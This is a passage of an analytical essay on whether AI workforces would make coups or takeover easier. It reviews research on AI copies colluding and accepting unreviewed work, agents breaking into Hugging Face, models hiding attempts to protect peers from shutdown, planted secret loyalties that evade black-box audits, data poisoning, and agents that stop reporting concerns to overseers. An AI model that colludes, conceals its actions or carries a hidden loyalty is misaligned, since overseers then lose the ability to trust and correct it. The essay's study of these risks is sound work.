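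Researchers have since tested how copies treat each other in simple economic games. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents in groups made up of a single model chose how many of their 20 tokens (play money) to contribute. Without a manager or any communication, copies of Anthropic's Claude cooperated 100 percent of the time, copies of DeepSeek 64 percent and copies of Grok 16 percent. Copies of Qwen all behaved identically but never cooperated, each keeping all its tokens.

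Models also don't consistently favour their own kind. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) describes a similar game in which the experimenters told some models that they were playing against themselves. This led most of the models to contribute less if their instructions favoured the common good, and more if their instructions favoured personal gain, though the differences were at most 4 points. A comparison of 25 models, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), found that most cooperated with other models about as much as with themselves, or less. Anthropic's leading models cooperated fully with an opponent that always cooperated and much less with one that never did, so they were responding to the opponent's behaviour and not just to whether it was the same kind of model. Games for play money are weak evidence about a coup, but they count against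 the assumption that copies will automatically act together.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) describes a more realistic experiment, in which copies of a model could cheat on coding tasks. It used 420 teams, each with three copies of one model and a fourth agent that followed a script. Each copy had its own task and five tests to pass, but one test contradicted the instructions. For example, the faulty test for a function that identifies leap years wrongly treated 1900 as one. A copy could pass all five tests only by cheating, and its instructions said that the team lead had criticised it for three earlier failures.

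When the scripted teammate stayed silent, 62.9 percent of the agents cheated. When it announced that it had cheated and that everyone did, the figure was 66.2 percent, and when it announced that it had reported the faulty test, 55.7 percent. These averages combine seven very different models. In Ozer and colleagues' earlier work on such tasks, two models never cheated and one always did, so a teammate's message could hardly change their behaviour. The effect came from models without a settled response, where one line in a chat changed what some copies did. A leader could predict how a million copies of a model with a settled response would behave, but with other models he would have to worry about what each copy had been reading.

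Copies can also start to break rules together. *PROVE* (2026) describes two agents that check each other's work over ten episodes and may accept it only after reading the complete log. The log is thousands of characters long and the agents can exchange only a thousand, so the rule requires them to reject everything. After working under this rule for a while, they begin to accept each other's work without reading it. The paper compares this with the agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI listed agents adopting one another's goals as one of the causes of that incident.

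The loyalty in such arrangements may be shallow. In one exploratory test in *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents running OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna had learned to collude in much the same way. They accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without the required log, while agents new to the task accepted 5 of 60. When an auditor then asked each agent whether its partner's log had arrived, none covered for its partner. The test involved only one model and ten starting histories, so other models may cover for their partners. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports research from Berkeley in which some models, without being told to, acted to save other models from being shut down and hid this when they thought people were watching.

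A human plotter wants every copy to obey him, while an AI acting alone needs its copies to share its aim. Copies that are fond of one another may be a problem for the plotter. If the AI's aim is in the weights, every copy already has it and the AI has nobody to recruit. If one copy acquired the aim from something it read or did, the other copies don't have it, and some of them may be monitoring the first for a company. That copy would have to approach the others as Labib approached young officers, with the same risk that one of them reports it.

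### Can anyone verify a model's loyalty?

An audit replaces a thousand separate vettings only if it works. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested this by building models with a secret loyalty and then trying to expose it. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, whose weights are public, to encourage users to commit extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit one politician. The models were meant to do this only if the user already held extreme views that would help that politician. The training data also included similar conversations that involved a different politician or lacked the extreme views, and in these the model refused.

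The training worked fairly well. The models showed the loyalty in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to bring it out. They showed it in at most 2.5 percent of conversations where the user lacked the relevant views and at most 1 percent of conversations about another politician. They behaved almost exactly as they had before the training on ordinary requests.

The audits were "black-box", so the auditors could study only a model's inputs and outputs. They questioned the models directly, wrote the first words of an answer or of a model's private notes for it to complete, and let it write the user's side of a conversation. They also bypassed the usual chat format. They tried each technique 30 times on each model. Auditors detected nothing when they knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what kind of conversation would activate it. When they knew the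 politician's name, the highest detection rate for any technique on any model was 17 percent, and many rates were still zero.

Without extra information, Petri, an AI agent that conducts audits automatically, could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones either. When its instructions included both the politician and the activating conditions, it elicited loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of its audits of the three loyal models. But the smallest ordinary model, which nobody had trained to be loyal, gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of audits in the same setup. An auditor who already suspects the right politician may therefore still wrongly flag an ordinary model as loyal.

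Examining the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate random samples of 100 transcripts for anything concerning, and it picked out planted examples even when they were only about 3 percent of the data, though with less precision. A careful saboteur might need far fewer, since Lamerton and Roger cite research by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters (weights). If those 250 were hidden among a million, a random sample of 100 would have about a 2.5 percent chance of including one. An auditor can read more of the data, but a chief executive who planted the documents may also decide which data the auditor sees.

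Broader tests of auditing have had more mixed results. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models for auditors to practise on, made by instilling 14 hidden behaviours with two methods and two levels of training against detection. An automated investigator did best with tools that help it question a model from the outside. Some other tools could produce the right hypothesis about a model's hidden behaviour, but the investigator didn't always use it well. Lamerton and Roger mention an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues, in which auditors who examined a model's internal workings recovered a hidden objective that direct questions never revealed. Lamerton and Roger did not try such methods on their own models.

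The Qwen models are small by the standards of 2026, and encouraging violence is a crude form of loyalty compared with the patient spying that Forethought imagines. Better auditors with access to the weights might have caught these models, but a more capable model might also have hidden its loyalty better. For now, a clean audit is only modest evidence that a model has no secret loyalty.

A plotter who plants a loyalty himself knows whose name to test for. But he still has to find out whether somebody else planted another loyalty first, and there he is in the same position as the auditors who found nothing. He also needs the loyalty to hold during the coup. The Qwen models failed to show their planted loyalty in about 30 percent of the conversations designed to activate it, and nobody could test a model beforehand under the real conditions of a coup.

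A plotter who copied an AI would therefore still have to do some vetting, but of the model's training data, the people and systems that trained it, and the audit, instead of each recruit. The amount of vetting would no longer grow with the size of the workforce, which removes the limit on growth that held back human conspiracies. Nothing in these experiments suggests that an audit must take years, as watching a recruit can. But present methods cannot give a plotter the assurance that the Free Officers had from fourteen years of friendship, and his whole plot would depend on a single judgement.

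### Who controls the hardware and the weights?

Copies of an AI need chips to run on, and somebody else usually owns the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. So a cloud company could in principle cut off an AI company whose chief executive was attempting a coup.

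Whoever controls the hardware would have to notice a conspiracy before stopping it, and a small one would be hard to notice. If 480,000 H100-equivalents could support 7 million digital workers, as Epoch AI estimated, 300 workers would need about 21. At the bottom of Epoch's range they would need 360, still a tiny part of what any large AI company uses. A landlord that sees only electricity and network traffic could not easily tell their work from customer service. Control of hardware is a much better safeguard against an AI workforce of hundreds of millions than against a small group. It also constrains an AI acting alone more than it constrains a chief executive or a president, because the AI must steal chips, rent them under a false name or find a person to do it.

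As another safeguard, Forethought proposes that developers train their models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty or get around security. Correlated failure would then help the defenders. A plotter can try another colonel if the first refuses, but if a model refuses reliably, so will every copy he starts.

However, whoever can train a model can also train the refusal out of it. Technical staff at AI companies routinely adjust models for their research, and Forethought warns that any such adjustment could produce a version that ignores the original rules. A leader might not need to retrain the system. He could tell it that the courts had approved his order, and an AI system is often less able than a human officer to check whether that is true. Refusals also have to withstand pressure. Most of the agents in Ozer and colleagues' experiment cheated even when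 their teammate was silent, though breaking a rule about a faulty test is very different from helping to overthrow a government.

For these reasons Forethought also wants several people to share control of the weights. Different teams would handle different stages of training, more than one person would review all the code, and nobody could decide alone to use a model without safeguards. Developers would also record a digital fingerprint of the weights after training, so that others could later check whether anyone had altered them. The fingerprint cannot reveal a loyalty that was already in the weights when it was recorded, so the people who oversee the training matter most.

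A plotter inside the company would then have to recruit some of them. Suppose he needs four, and each has a one-in-ten chance of agreeing. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four agree is one in 10,000, and anyone who refuses may report him. He can improve his odds by appointing friends to those posts, which takes time, or by replacing the posts with AI systems that already obey him, which his colleagues may notice and resist. Four people are far fewer than the 300 or so the Free Officers recruited, but he would still have to judge their loyalty as Nasser did.

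## How do one leader's attention and lifespan limit power, and would AI lift those limits?

Even a leader with a loyal workforce has to decide what people should do, find out whether they did it and settle their quarrels, and he has no more hours in the day than they do. Someone who seizes a ministry overnight may need years to learn what goes on inside it.

### Span of control and loss through layers

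In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to count the relationships a manager has to keep in mind. A manager with n subordinates deals with each of them alone, which gives n relationships. The manager also deals with each one while some of the others are present, and people behave differently in front of colleagues. Graicunas counted every combination of listeners separately, which adds n(2^(n-1) - 1). The subordinates also deal with one another, and counting these relationships in both directions adds n(n - 1). The total is n(2^(n-1) + n - 1), or 100 for five subordinates and 1,080 for eight.

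The formula shows why the work of managing people can grow faster than their number, and why leaders of large organisations put managers between themselves and everyone else. But no manager handles 1,080 relationships. Most of the combinations never meet, and the formula gives yearly contact the same weight as daily contact.

Those managers also lose some of the leader's intent as they pass his orders down. If the leader and everyone below him can each direct seven people, the first four layers hold 7, 49, 343 and 2,401 people, or 2,800 in total, so an organisation of 10,000 needs a fifth. If each layer passes on 90 percent of what the leader intended, 59 percent (0.9^5) reaches the bottom. If reports on the results lose as much on the way back up, the leader's picture of what happened to his order is only about 35 percent complete. With a span of 22, he would need only three layers and 73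 percent of his intent would reach the bottom, but each manager would have about a third as much time for each subordinate.

The economist Oliver Williamson used this kind of loss in 1967 to explain why firms do not grow without limit. The 90 percent figure here is invented. Orders that call for judgement lose more on the way than simple written orders, which can reach everyone intact.

People also distort reports on purpose. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that the more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn about what they think of him, because his enemies praise him as loudly as his friends do. He called this the "dictator's dilemma". Fear also gives officials a reason to hide bad news. In 1958, during China's Great Leap Forward, local officials competed to report enormous harvests to Mao Zedong's government, which at first claimed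 375 million tonnes of grain and later revised the figure to about 200 million. Meanwhile, the state had taken grain from the villages based on the false reports, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. A ruler can set up rival agencies to check on one another, but then he has to read their reports and decide which to believe.

### The case that AI would lift the limit on attention

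*What fully automated firms will look like*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes how AI might solve these problems for a company. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot oversee 200,000 employees himself. The company therefore has about 30,000 middle managers, and he relies on filtered reports. Patel imagines replacing all the managers with copies of an AI version of Pichai. The copies could plan every product, review every change to the software and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" would absorb whatever they had learned, so little information would get lost on its way up or down.

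Patel says he is 25 percent sure that this roughly describes how such firms would work. He assumes that AI systems will be able to do almost anything a person can, and that there will be some way to merge what separate copies have learned.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that the cost of coordinating people limits how large a company can usefully grow. This cost rises faster than the number of employees, and at some size it cancels the many advantages large companies have over small ones. Wei Dai thinks this happens because employees want different things, so they withhold information, play politics and have to be monitored. If every worker were an artificial general intelligence devoted to the chief executive, he expects almost all of these costs would disappear. A country might then place its whole economy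 under copies of one system that serves a supreme leader, and outcompete countries that refused to do the same.

Even workers who want exactly the same thing have to tell one another what they are doing. Wei Dai's argument doesn't account for the effort this takes, so its strength depends on how much effort is needed.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot and much of it is hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this objection because it can turn local knowledge into data that the centre can collect, and lets the centre process far more of that data. They point out that companies began doing this long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system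 to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

In their model, a headquarters deals with N local managers but can process only K of their operations. Central ownership is more efficient if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N - 1)),

where λ is the factor by which central coordination raises the value of a manager's effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could get without headquarters. Suppose there are 100 managers and α is 0.5. If headquarters can process ten operations, coordination has to make the managers' effort about 15 times as valuable before the condition is met. If AI lets it process all 100, a factor of just over 1.5 is enough. Central control may also pay below these thresholds, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

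Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local. AI systems do badly in rare situations with little data, a machine on the spot can react faster than a distant one, and laws may require a human to decide. They think such cases will become a smaller part of the economy as AI improves.

Their argument applies less well to rulers than to retailers, because a shop's till records what people bought whether or not they like the owner, while a frightened official decides what to record. An AI that read every harvest report in China in 1958 would have seen the same false numbers as Mao. It would have done better only with evidence that officials could not easily fake, such as satellite images. AI can also read millions of private messages, but people who know this have a reason to praise the ruler in those too.

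### How much does coordination cost a group of agents?

Experiments show that only some work divides well among AI agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with small groups in 260 configurations, giving both the same computing budget. Groups with a central coordinator did 81 percent better than a single agent at financial analysis, where one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings. Every type of group did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent at planning tasks in the video game Minecraft. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted it. The groups split these steps into separate jobs and used up their budget on messages about them.

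Across all the tests, extra agents lowered performance by an average of 0.3 percent, though this figure depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose. Extra agents also tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded at more than about 45 percent of the tasks.

Much larger groups have done well on software that many agents can build at once. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol six hours to rebuild complex programs without internet access. On one of these programs, the document converter pandoc, a group of 128 agents passed more than 30 percent of the tests within half an hour. A group of 32 took 60 minutes to reach that level and a group of eight took 90, while a single agent was still below 30 percent after two hours.

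The gains shrank as the groups grew. On pandoc, going from one agent to 128 added 17 percentage points to the final score, and going from 128 to 1,024 added four. Zhan and colleagues had also removed the central coordinator, because its capacity limits how many workers a group can use. The agents chose their own tasks and announced them to the rest, whereas Patel pictures a central mind that directs its copies.

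Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) test Wei Dai's idea more closely in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a model to work in groups where one copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others as specialists. All the agents have the same weights and receive the same reward for the group's result, so they have little reason to compete. They still spent 12 percent of their working time on coordination when there was one specialist, and 30 percent when there were eight. That left the nine agents in the larger group with about as much time for other work as six agents who didn't have to coordinate.

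| Task | Score of one agent | Score of a group | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% with a central coordinator | Kim and colleagues |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% to 34.6%, depending on the type of group | Kim and colleagues |
| Olympiad-level proofs | 23.8% | 45.2% with up to four hires, 39.0% with up to eight | Zarov and colleagues |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3% | 41.6% with up to eight hires | Zarov and colleagues |
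| Rebuilding pandoc | 33.9% | 50.9% with 128 agents, 55.1% with 1,024 | Zhan and colleagues |

Zarov and colleagues' groups of agents developed middle managers instead of having every agent talk to every other, which would have made coordination take even more time. Lead engineers rose from about 1 percent of the specialists hired for software projects early in training to 11 percent by the end. A chief executive with a lead engineer read the lead's work 25 times as often as the other specialists' work, and looked at the others' work 89 percent less than in comparable teams without a lead. Each copy had its own context, so the chief executive, like a human one, could not follow everything. However, the lead engineers did most of the building themselves, which human middle managers rarely do.

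Zarov and colleagues also made a single agent keep working until it had written as much text as a group of eight specialists and their chief executive. This recovered about four fifths of the group's advantage but took three times as long. The groups' main benefit was speed, which matters for how fast power can be gathered.

Groups of agents running some older models stopped improving at a very small size. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents running the open model Qwen2.5-72B answered 61 percent of a set of abstract algebra questions correctly in pairs, 73 percent in groups of four and 65 percent in groups of eight. The contrast with the thousand agents that worked on pandoc may come from better models or from work that is easier to divide. In September 2026 OpenAI reported using about 10,000 agents at once to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem,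 a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the effort cost millions of dollars and began only a week before the announcement. Nobody can judge how well a government has been run in the way that mathematicians can check a finished proof.

### Errors and bad advice

A mistake by one agent can spread to others. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent's instructions and tracked how many others adopted it. In a chain of agents, the error advanced one step at a time. It can spread faster in a dense network, because an agent may receive the same error from several neighbours. If each neighbour independently has a 20 percent chance of convincing an agent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 67 percent.

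A central coordinator can catch some of these errors. Kim and colleagues estimate that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, and that a coordinator cut this to 4.4 times. These figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, but the groups failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent.

A leader who asks many copies of an AI for advice may get few independent opinions, because copies tend to agree. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) calculate that N agents are worth N/(1 + (N - 1)ρ) independent opinions, where ρ measures how closely their answers agree. On hard multiple-choice questions, ρ was about 0.85 after the agents had debated, so thirty agents were worth about 1.2 independent opinions. On mathematical problems with open answers, thirty agents that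 debated were worth about 1.8, and thirty that only rechecked their own work were worth about six. Mixing different models helped, but changing how the agents communicated did not.

Most of these models were small, and agreement is fine if the shared answer is right. But a ruler who asks thirty copies of a model whether his plan will work may think he has heard thirty opinions when he has heard roughly one. Copies with the same blind spot could mislead him through a form of correlated failure, which requires neither disloyalty nor the fear that led Mao's officials to hide the truth.

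### What if a human stays in charge?

An AI in charge of its own copies still has to coordinate them, but it doesn't have to wait for a person to read anything. A human ruler who wants to know what his AI workforce is doing is limited by how fast he can read. If he reads summaries for ten hours a day and spends two minutes on each, he gets through 300. If a thousand agents each send him one decision a day, he can check 30 percent of the decisions. With a million agents, he can check 0.03 percent.

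Software companies already have this problem on a smaller scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in completed pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code. The average active developer submitted 21 a month before the order and 44 in April 2026.

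Colleagues were supposed to review these changes. The number of changes had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviewers commented on about 21 percent of changes, down from about 39 percent, and still approved roughly half without comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month, as before.

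The company therefore doubled its output despite people's limited attention, because they let more work through unread. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, so the company may have lost little. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects. It would also be a poor way to detect sabotage, because saboteurs would try to keep their changes from being noticed.

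Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects at 224 organisations that work on AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. For developers who ran fleets of agents, the figure was below 30 percent. It had already been only about 50 percent for the same developers in early 2024, before such agents were in use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes humans wrote with AI were closed without explicit review.

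AI help with the reading doesn't seem to have solved the problem yet. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a survey in which 79 percent of developers used AI to understand the changes they had to review, but reviewing with AI was not associated with less trouble from the growing volume. The developers with the most to review may have been the most likely to use AI, so the survey can't show whether it helped them.

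A ruler would face the same choice as these reviewers. He can slow his agents down to a pace he can follow, or he can approve work he has not read and move as fast as they do. Approving unread work would speed up a bid for power, but he would then depend entirely on the agents' loyalty. Patel expects a similar problem in automated firms. He thinks the AI managers would know everything about the firm while the shareholders knew as little as they do now, so the shareholders would find it harder to make the managers serve them.

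His agents might also stop telling him things. Zarov and colleagues ran 300 simulations in which agents could take control from a human committee and could report concerns to an independent inspector. None of the agents took control. Early in training, they reported at least one concern in every simulation, but from the middle of training onwards they contacted the inspector or the committee in at most 7 percent of simulations. Zarov and colleagues suspect the reports dropped off because the training never rewarded reports to outsiders, but they did not test this explanation. A developer could reward such reports, which Zarov and colleagues plan to try.

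### What happens when a ruler dies?

Lifespan limits someone who wants to build an empire over several decades, or keep a country on one course for even longer, but it rarely limits a plot that takes three years. Alexander the Great died in 323 BC at 32, and his generals divided his empire among themselves.

Modern dictatorships usually survive a ruler's death. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92 percent of cases. The people around a dead ruler want to keep their positions, and they can often agree on a successor before outsiders organise against them.

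The ruler's aims may not survive as well. Within a month of Mao's death in September 1976, his successors had arrested his widow and three of her closest allies, and by the end of 1978 the party had begun to move towards a market economy. In Spain, Francisco Franco chose Prince Juan Carlos to succeed him, but after Franco died in November 1975, the new king supported a transition to democracy. Spain held free elections in June 1977. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents, and found that economic growth often changed afterwards, especially in autocracies. This suggests individual rulers matter even where the institutions around them stay in place.

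A ruler can choose an heir early and train him, but an heir with supporters may not want to wait. If the ruler names nobody, his followers have to guess who will succeed him, and they may start fighting before he dies.

### Could AI preserve one set of aims indefinitely?

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could keep an institution pursuing the same goals for millions of years, and possibly trillions. They argue that this would be feasible, not that it is likely.

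They first argue that, although a ruler's written wishes can decay or leave questions open, an institution could store a detailed record of its goals in many places and correct errors by comparing the copies. If each of three copies has an independent 1 percent chance of a fault at a given point in the record, the chance that at least two are faulty at that point is about 0.03 percent. The record could include whole AI systems, which later generations could run again and consult about unforeseen cases.

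The institution would then need staff who pursued those goals. Human successors have ambitions of their own, as Franco's did. AI systems could pass the goals on without growing old, and if one drifted from those goals, the institution could restart it from stored weights. The institution would also need to be strong enough to stop everyone else from overthrowing it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore consider one that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up and defend. They also assume that developers will know how to give an AI system the goals they intend.

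Today's AI systems do not stay in use for long. Kim and colleagues could not include Claude Sonnet 3.7 in their last two sets of tests because Anthropic had withdrawn it in February 2026, a year after its release. Companies replace their models because newer ones are better, and a ruler with capable rivals would feel the same pressure to upgrade.

Aims can change with every replacement. Zarov and colleagues tested their model at several points in training with a game in which agents decide how much of their money to put into a common pool. Halfway through training, the agents contributed 81 percent. Fifty training steps later they contributed 31 percent, and by the end contributions had recovered only to about 50 percent. Nobody had changed the kind of reward or told the agents to become less generous. When the rules allowed agents to punish one another, contributions stayed between 94 and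 97 percent throughout, so enforcement may keep behaviour steady even when the agents' disposition shifts.

Small risks of this kind add up. If each new version has a 99 percent chance of keeping the last one's aims, the original aims have about a 50 percent chance of surviving 70 replacements. At two replacements a year, that would take 35 years, less time than Fidel Castro ruled Cuba.

This evidence doesn't refute the argument for lock-in. Zarov and colleagues were not trying to preserve a disposition, and a group that was trying could compare each new version with the old one before handing anything over. The group would need better loyalty checks than today's audits. A company can also keep the weights of a model it withdraws and run the model again, so today's models have short careers because companies choose to withdraw them.

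The pressure to replace AI models comes mostly from competition. A group still struggling for power would risk falling behind if it stopped upgrading, but a group that had already won could stop. AI may therefore do more to help a regime keep power across generations than to help anyone gain it.

An AI acting alone would risk being succeeded by AIs with different goals. A human ruler would still die, leaving an AI workforce loyal only to him with no one to obey. He could tell it in advance to follow his written wishes or to obey a named heir. But if the people who hold the model's weights can still retrain it, they may end up fighting over it as Alexander's generals fought over his empire.

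## How long can a group keep a plot secret, and would AI agents do better?

A plot that takes years to prepare needs everyone in it to keep quiet for years. Each extra month is another chance for someone to quarrel with a colleague, lose a document or confide in the wrong friend. If AI cut preparation to days, there would be much less time for the secret to get out.

How much safer that would make them depends on how the risk of exposure builds up. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a simple formula for it. He wanted to show that hundreds of thousands of people could not have faked the moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer, but the formula applies to any shared secret. The chance that the secret comes out within t years is

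L = 1 - exp(-t(1 - (1 - p)^N)),

where N is the number of people who know it and p is the chance that any one of them gives it away in a year, on purpose or by accident. All N stay quiet for a year with probability (1 - p)^N, so 1 - (1 - p)^N is the chance of at least one leak in a year. Grimes uses this as the group's hazard rate. He assumes that leaks are independent, that a single leak ends the conspiracy and that outsiders never discover it for themselves.

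Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders revealed. In 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden disclosed PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency (NSA) spied on internet users. In 1972 Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers had withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for 25 years. In 1998 Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound methods in the FBI's forensic work, which he had been writing to his superiors about since 1992. For each case Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time the secret came out, and solved for p.

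| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Yearly leak chance per person (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10^-6, or 1 in 244,000 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10^-6, or 1 in 238,000 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10^-4, or 1 in 4,080 |

Grimes chose high head counts because a larger N gives a lower p, and he wanted his estimates to favour the conspirators. His count of 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, and far fewer people probably knew about the programme. If only 300 did, the same calculation gives a p of 4.09 × 10^-4, which is higher than the figure for the FBI. The sixty-fold gap between the two cases may therefore reflect the head counts rather than how well people kept quiet.

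At the highest of the three values, a plot with 1,000 members has about a 22 percent chance of a leak in any one year. The chance is about 89 percent over ten years and about 0.6 percent over ten days. When the risk is small, it depends roughly on the number of members multiplied by the time, so a thousand people who keep a secret for ten days run about the same risk as three people who keep it for ten years. If the formula is right, acting quickly protects a plot as much as keeping it small.

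### Problems with the formula

In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out that Grimes's calculations are wrong when the number of conspirators changes over time, because he put a changing hazard rate into an equation that works only for a constant one. In one of his examples, 5,000 people share a secret and their number halves every ten years. The probability he calculates that the secret has come out peaks at 12 percent after 14 years and then falls, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. The correct method, which adds up the risk from each moment, gives about 20 percent after 14 years, rising towards 30 percent.

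Chris Bauch, the paper's editor, accepted the correction but replied that the error does not affect groups of constant size, on which Grimes based his conclusions. Another reader, Martin Robbins, objected that nobody could get a general value of p from three cases when the value in one was more than fifty times that in the others. Bauch answered that three estimates were better than none, and that Grimes had used the lowest.

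Using the lowest value of p is cautious if the aim is to show that enormous conspiracies fail, but it gives little help in judging a coup. The 1,000 plotters have about a 4 percent chance of exposure over ten years with the lowest p and an 89 percent chance with the highest. All three cases are secrets that came out. A sample that included well-kept secrets might give a lower p, though nobody knows how to collect one. None of the three was a plot to seize power, where an informer may expect a large reward and a member who stays may expect to be executed.

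*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the correct method for a group whose size changes. Applied to the Free Officers, it shows that growing late makes a leak much less likely. If they doubled every six months from five members to about 320, their average membership over the three years was about 76. At the highest leak rate per member (p), they had about a 5 percent chance of a leak from inside, compared with about 19 percent for a group that had 300 members from the start. The king seems to have got their names anyway. They may have been unlucky, or people may leak coups more readily than surveillance programmes.

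Another flaw in the formula matters more for fast plots. Grimes's hazard rate cannot exceed one leak a year, however many people know the secret, because (1 - p)^N cannot fall below zero. At the highest p, a 1 in 4,080 chance that a given person leaks in a year, the formula gives a million conspirators only a 2.7 percent chance of exposure in ten days. But a million people with that chance of leaking would produce about 245 leaks a year on average, or almost seven in ten days, so exposure is nearly certain.

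The limit also makes the answer depend on the unit of time. In 2021 Grimes counted in weeks, which allows up to one leak a week, and found that a conspiracy of about 887,000 drug company employees would have a 95 percent chance of exposure within 45 weeks. The 2016 formula, which counts in years, gives about 3.1 years for the same people with almost the same p. Multiplying p by N instead removes this dependence. For a plot with 1,000 members, the change makes little difference, giving a 91 percent chance of exposure over ten years and a 0.7 percent chance over ten days. But Grimes's formula cannot support a claim that a very large group would be safe if it moved quickly.

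A conspiracy can survive a leak. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters that his superiors ignored, and people raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, years before Buxtun exposed it.

### Does the risk come per day or per action?

Grimes assumes that people leak at a steady rate, however active they are. This fits leaks caused by a guilty conscience or drunken boasting. It fits less well when the plotters' own actions give them away, as when they telephone each other, buy weapons or approach an officer who turns out to be an informer. If a plot needs a certain number of such actions, doing them faster does not make any of them safer.

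Suppose the 1,000 plotters each send 100 messages a year about the plot, or a million in ten years, and each message has about a 1 in 460,000 chance of exposing them. Over ten years, their chance of exposure is again about 89 percent. If they do all the work in ten days but still have to send a million messages, the chance remains 89 percent, rather than the 0.6 percent it would be if the risk depended only on time. If half of the original risk came from the passing of time and half from the messages, finishing in ten days would reduce the chance to about 66 percent.

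Hurrying could even make exposure more likely, because a rushed group has to divide its work among people who then need to keep one another informed. If this tripled the number of messages, and all the risk came from messages, the chance of exposure would rise to about 99.9 percent. Speed would still help the plotters somewhat, because anyone who intercepted a message would have less time to act on it.

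Communication seems to be a large part of the risk for criminals. In *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks* (2008), Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones quote a former drug smuggler who says international dealers have to make thousands of phone calls, and that those who claim never to use the phone "are either lying or not doing any business". He also found that elaborate codes soon caused disastrous misunderstandings, so smugglers spoke plainly enough for anyone listening to understand. In an overview of criminal and terrorist networks, the sociologist Nick Crossley warns that every exchange of information or resources might attract attention.

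The kind of risk also depends on how the authorities search. Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006), in *How to Organize Crime*, compare police who watch particular people with police who look for criminal activity. If officers look for drug deals, a dealer who does more business runs a greater risk. But when preparations consist of legal acts, such as meetings or flying lessons, no single act gives the police a reason to investigate, so they have to choose whom to watch. Until late on, much of a bid for power also consists of legal acts, such as hiring, lobbying and buying computers. Each action is therefore less risky than a smuggler's, and how long the plot lasts may matter more.

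Nobody has measured how much of the risk in real plots comes from the passage of time and how much from the plotters' actions. *Conspiracies as Structure and Perception* notes that most researchers reconstruct conspiracies from individual investigations, so they cannot see how differences in outside scrutiny affected the plots. A trial record may list every meeting the defendants held, but it cannot show how many similar meetings went unnoticed elsewhere.

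### What secrecy costs a group

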